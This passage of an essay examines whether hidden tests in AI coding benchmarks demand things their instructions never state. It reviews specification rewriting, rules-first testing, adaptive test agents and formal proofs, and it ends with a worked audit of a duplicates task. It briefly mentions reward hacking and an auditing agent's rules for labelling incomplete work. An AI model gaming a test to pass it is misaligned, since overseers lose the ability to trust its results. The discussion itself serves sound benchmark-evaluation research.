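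Three models from different companies then compared 6,688 specifications with the hidden tests. All three accepted 4,989 (74.6%) at the first reading. For the other 1,699, they reported 8,539 missing requirements, or about five per specification. GPT-5.6 rewrote most of the rejected specifications, and Claude Fable 5 rewrote some of the rest. All three models reviewed every new version and accepted 1,389 of GPT-5.6's and 70 of Fable 5's. Cuadron and Gupta discarded the last 62 disputed specifications. They lost another 560 as a result, because BOBA gives agents 20 consecutive changes from one project and each discarded specification broke up a sequence.

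Requiring unanimity lets the strictest reviewer block a specification alone. GPT-5.6 initially rejected 21.5% of the specifications, about twice as many as either of the other reviewers. Cuadron and Gupta admit that the writers and reviewers had all seen the hidden tests, so even a unanimous verdict is weak evidence.

Attempts by models that hadn't seen the tests are better evidence. Before the review, two models tried to build each change from its specification alone, and between them they solved 78% of the changes that ended up in the benchmark. The models may have solved some of these from memory, since most of the code was public before their training ended. After the attempts, the reviewers also approved new wording for nearly a quarter of the specifications.

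Running programs also exposed a fault that the reviewers had missed. In 14 of the 20-change sequences, a model failed a hidden test when it built on its own earlier code but passed the same test when it built on the developers' code. The test depended on how the developers had written an earlier change, not on what that change's specification required. Cuadron and Gupta removed these sequences. They have planned a human review of 80 requests but haven't yet reported results.

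The biggest drawback of this method is that it treats the tests as correct by definition. If a test enforces a developer's mistake, the specification will require the builder to repeat it, and the model that wrote the specifications was instructed to ignore bug reports that disagreed with the tests. The paper therefore says that BOBA measures "fixed-test correctness, not user intent". The specifications are also much longer than ordinary requests, with a median of 493 words compared with 143 in SWE-bench Verified.

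### Writing the rules before the tests

Test authors can avoid many unfair demands by settling the rules before they write new tests. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much this helps. One model wrote a small Python function from a short request, and another wrote tests without seeing the code. In one version, the tester had only the request and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. In the other, it also had a list of rules and wrote one test for each. Both versions used the same number of tests.

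Haeri and Ghelichi compared tests with and without rules that restated the documentation for eight functions from Python's standard library, such as one that shortens a text to a given width. They described each function briefly under a new name, so that models couldn't just recall it, and used the real function to decide which programs were correct. Without the rules, the tests rejected correct programs in 23 of 34 checks (68%). With the rules, they rejected no correct programs and caught every faulty one.

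The false rejections came from guesses. In another task, a function turns a positive whole number into a spreadsheet column name, so 1 becomes A and 27 becomes AA. All three sets of tests from the version without rules required an error for 0, but the reference solution returns an empty string. The specification doesn't cover 0, which isn't positive, so a builder could fail by either raising an error or returning an empty string.

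The 68% is near the top of the range and comes from only 17 correct programs, each checked by two sets of tests. On seven functions from two machine-learning libraries, the tests without rules rejected no correct programs in 36 checks, though they missed 60% of the faulty ones. On HumanEval+, where the instructions are usually complete, the rules made no difference. All these tasks were small, so the results may not apply to changes in large projects.

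The rules also have to be correct. When Haeri and Ghelichi asked a model to write the rules, focusing on errors and edge cases, the resulting tests caught every faulty program but rejected correct ones 33% of the time. One invented rule required a function for reading Roman numerals to reject lowercase letters, although the reference accepts them. Writing down a rule takes a minute, but whoever writes it has to know what the program should do.

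Writing the rules first makes the tests match what the author intended, but they are fair to whoever writes the program only if that person or model also receives the rules or can infer them. The models that wrote the programs in this experiment were given the short request but not the rules. One request was for a function that keeps a number between a lower and an upper limit, and the rules required an error if the lower limit was above the upper one. Programs without this check counted as faulty, although the equivalent function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, doesn't make the check either.

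### Loosening the tests

If a task's author doesn't care about a detail, loosening the test makes more sense than lengthening the instruction. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a Django task to phase out the filter `length_is` in favor of `length`. The hidden test checks the warning's type and exact wording, but the task never gives the wording. A looser test could check the type and whether the message mentions `length`, since the task names the replacement.

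It is hard to loosen one of a test's requirements without weakening others. Some of Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests accepted incomplete fixes, even though they rejected the unrepaired code and accepted the reference solution.

A better safeguard is to collect several correct programs and several plausible wrong ones, and run them all after every change to the tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) does this when adding tests, which carries the opposite risk of rejecting correct programs. On one problem, the new tests rejected 26 wrong programs that had previously passed, but also three that the researchers had classed as correct. Inspection supported the new tests. The paper warns that when many similar programs fail together, they may share a bug, or the new test may have changed the problem.

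Somebody must first decide which programs are correct, and similarity to the reference solution is a poor guide. *TestJack* instructs its auditing agent to treat the specification as "the oracle of record", so a program that satisfies it isn't defective merely because it differs from the reference.

### Tests that adapt to each program

A fixed test must call functions by name, which is a problem if the builder is free to choose the names. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, released in June 2026, avoids this problem in its tasks that add features. For each one, an expert writes a recipe for checking the new behavior. After a builder submits a program, a separate agent follows the recipe to write tests that fit that program. In the pylint task, such an agent could check whether the diagrams show type hints, whatever the builder had called the helper function.

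The requests can be short because the tests check behavior. One of the benchmark's bug reports has 549 characters and names almost nothing in the code. Snorkel AI contrasts it with a SWE-Bench Pro instruction for a different task, which has 5,888 characters and refers to the code about 32 times.

The extra agent typically adds 11% to the running time and 6% to the token cost. To check each recipe, Snorkel AI runs the agent three times on the reference solution and three times on an empty change, and drops the task if the reference fails even once. These runs don't test the difficult cases, where the agent must accept a correct program with an unusual design or reject one that is nearly right.

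The second danger is greater because the agent adapts its tests to the program it is grading. Haeri and Ghelichi hid the programs from their testers because a model that sees faulty code tends to treat the fault as intended. A recipe that specifies the expected results reduces this risk, but those results must then be fair, as in an ordinary test. Two builders may also get different grades because they faced different tests.

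FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, uses a related method. According to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), a language model edits the test environment to match each program's implementation details. Building the tasks carefully also took a lot of time. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that the open-source developers who built them spent more than 40 hours on each.

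### Formal specifications and proofs

Proofs could also replace tests. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues want benchmarks to include tasks with a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do (*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*). The builder submits a program and a proof that it meets the specification for every possible input, and a computer checks the proof. By contrast, if a fault affects one input in 10,000, then 1,000 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905).

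Proofs could also make grading fairer. If the builder receives the formal specification, every requirement for the program's behavior is in the text, and any program that provably meets those requirements passes, however it is written.

The usual reply is that someone must still check that the formal text matches what the author meant. For the duplicates task, the specification "no value occurs twice in the output" would be precise, but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. One of Amrollahi and colleagues' specifications has the same gap. It covers a SymPy function that lists *derangements*, which are rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. The specification requires every rearrangement that the function accepts to be a derangement, so a function that rejected all of them would comply. The gap was deliberate, because the specification only had to expose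 one known bug, but an author could easily leave a similar gap by accident.

Amrollahi and colleagues accept that such errors are a danger, and want human experts to review each specification while a benchmark is being built. They argue that this is easier than reviewing tests, because reviewers may disagree about whether a formal text captures the author's intention but not about what it literally means. This is an advantage over a sentence like "Remove duplicates from the list", whose literal meaning reviewers could dispute.

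Reviewing a formal specification is still difficult. *Verus-SpecGym* studies how well models translate 581 programming problems into formal specifications. It notes that expert translations are expensive and that language models acting as judges can miss subtle mistakes. It therefore checks each translation against the problem's official tests and inputs that competitors devised to break wrong programs, so the check still relies on tests, which the specification was supposed to replace.

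Requiring proofs also makes the task harder for the builder. On 189 small tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 proved 15% of its programs correct, while another 60% passed the tests but were proved neither correct nor incorrect. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are weak evidence of what agents can prove now. But a benchmark that requires proofs will always measure skill at proving as well as programming, and Amrollahi and colleagues say that extending the method to changes across many files is still an open problem. Their formalizations of six SWE-bench bugs, chosen from about twenty attempts, had a median length of 28 lines.

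### Is a sufficiently detailed specification already a program?

Adding detail in plain English has a limit too. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), Gabriella Gonzalez argues that a text precise enough to produce a working program reliably must turn into code or something very like it. The main example is Symphony, an OpenAI program for managing coding agents, which OpenAI invites people to rebuild from a written specification. The specification lists database fields, gives a formula for how long to wait before each retry, and includes whole procedures in a made-up programming language. Gonzalez had Claude Code build Symphony from it in Haskell. The result had several bugs and made no progress on a sample request to create an empty repository.

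Gonzalez is right about the effort, since deciding how long the program should wait before its third retry takes as much thought in English as in code. But the stronger claim, that the text must become a program, doesn't hold in general. For example, "Return the values that occur exactly once, in their original order" determines the output for any list of whole numbers without specifying a method. Symphony's specification, though detailed, is a sixth as long as the version of the program that OpenAI supplies with it.

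An agent can fail to follow even a complete specification, so the failed attempt in Haskell doesn't show that the specification left anything out. In Gonzalez's other example, the data format YAML has an extremely detailed specification and a public set of tests, yet most programs that read YAML don't fully conform. A test of a published YAML rule is fair even to a builder who fails it.

The argument is most persuasive as a warning about the effort a complete specification takes. A user who settled every detail in advance would have done much of the work they wanted to delegate. Giving the builder a running program to imitate avoids having to write out those details, but it's only possible if such a program already exists.

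### The case for leaving obvious requirements unstated

A deeper objection to any repair that adds detail to the instruction is that it leaves less of the agent's own judgment to test. Suppose a task asks for a small version-control program, which saves and restores earlier versions of a project's files. The instruction doesn't forbid overwriting files outside the project's folder. A good engineer would prevent that without being told, and a user who lost other files would rightly blame the builder. If a reviewer adds that rule to the instruction, most agents will probably follow it, and the benchmark will no longer show which of them would have thought of it.

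Snorkel AI designed its benchmark around this concern. It argues that people now give agents the work of senior engineers, and its tests can enforce important practices that the project follows but the request doesn't mention. The weakness Snorkel AI wants to measure appeared in Haeri and Ghelichi's study, where every model's first program on four extra tasks left out at least one check for invalid input. Listing the checks in the request would have concealed this.

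An author who already knows the answer will overestimate how obvious it is, as the missing check in NumPy suggests. The author should therefore be able to cite evidence for each unstated requirement. This evidence could be a pattern in the existing code, a public standard that the task names, or the work of several engineers who met the requirement without seeing the tests. Language models are a poor substitute for those engineers because models often share the same habits.

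Evaluations should also grade stated and unstated requirements separately. A program that does everything the instruction asks but overwrites other files has followed its instructions and shown poor judgment. A single failing grade hides that difference, and it doesn't establish reward hacking. *TestJack* instructs its auditing agent to choose the milder label of incomplete work when the evidence is ambiguous, and to "label mechanisms, not motives" unless the audited agent has stated its motive outright.

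The most informative method is to run each task twice, once with the short request and once with the detail added. Senior SWE-Bench allows something like this because every task has a "guided" version with optional hints.

| Short request | Detail added | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The agent inferred the requirement, guessed it or remembered it |
| Fail | Pass | The agent could do the work but didn't infer the requirement |
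| Fail | Fail | The agent couldn't do the work, or the test has another fault |
| Pass | Fail | Chance, since agents' results vary between runs |

If nearly every agent fails the short version and passes the guided one, the requirement was probably unavailable in the short version. If some agents pass the short version and others fail, it probably measures a difference between them. Running everything twice doubles the cost, so benchmark authors could start with the tasks that no agent solves. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* flagged 85% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved. Snorkel AI lists a success rate of 0% for 32 of its 50 public tasks. Its standard for success includes code quality, so many of these tasks may be fair but hard, and running guided versions would help to find out.

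### A worked audit of the duplicates task

Suppose the builder receives the sentence "Remove duplicates from the list", an empty function named `remove_duplicates(items)` and the rest of a small Python project. Another function in the project calls this one and reports how many items were removed by subtracting the length of the result from the length of the original list. The author's reference solution keeps only the values that occur exactly once in the original list. The hidden tests check seven requirements.

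| Demand | What the builder can know | Grade | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 7] stays [4, 7] | Nothing in the list is a duplicate | Entailed | Keep |
| [] gives [] | An empty list has nothing to remove | Inferable | Keep |
| The original list doesn't change | The other function needs its original length | Inferable | Keep |
| [1, 2, 2, 3] gives [1, 3] | Common practice suggests [1, 2, 3] | Unavailable | State |
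| [3, 1] keeps its order | Most programmers keep the order, but some sort | Disputed | Relax |
| [1, 1.0] gives [] | Python treats the two as equal, but the author never considered the case | Incidental | Relax |
| `None` gives an error that reads "expected a list" | The instruction covers only lists | Unavailable | Delete |

The fourth demand matters most because it determines what the program is for. Loosening the test can't fix it, because a test that also accepted [1, 2, 3] would accept programs that don't do what the author wants. The author should instead change the instruction to "Delete every value that occurs more than once, including its first copy."

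The third demand can stay unstated because a builder can work it out from the project's calling code. If the function shortened the original list, the report would show that no items had been removed. The author should record the calling code next to the test so that a later reviewer doesn't have to find it again. If someone removes that code from the project, builders can no longer infer the demand, and the author must state it or drop it.

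Whether a test should require a particular order is less clear. Nearly every leading submission passed the similar test that Aggarwal and Hu flagged in SWE-bench Verified, so a test author could defend keeping the requirement. But if nothing in the project depends on the order, rejecting a program that sorts its output does little to improve the test. The author can sort both lists before comparing them. Comparing them as Python sets would wrongly accept [1, 3, 3], because sets ignore repetition as well as order.

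For [1, 1.0], the test should accept either an empty list or both numbers, depending on whether the builder treats them as equal. It should still reject [1], because the rule keeps no copies of a duplicated number. The test for `None` should be removed because its author would have to invent the expected result, as with the error for column 0.

The author can then try the repaired tests on a few programs. The reference and a version that sorts its output should both pass. A program should fail if it keeps the first copy of each value, always returns [4, 7], or changes the original list. Finally, a programmer who has seen neither the tests nor the reference should write the function from the new instruction and the project's code.

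With the new sentence, the task no longer tests whether an agent would notice that "Remove duplicates" has two common meanings. An author who wants to measure that should keep the old sentence, accept both [1, 3] and [1, 2, 3], and record separately whether the agent asked which meaning the user wanted or reported its choice.
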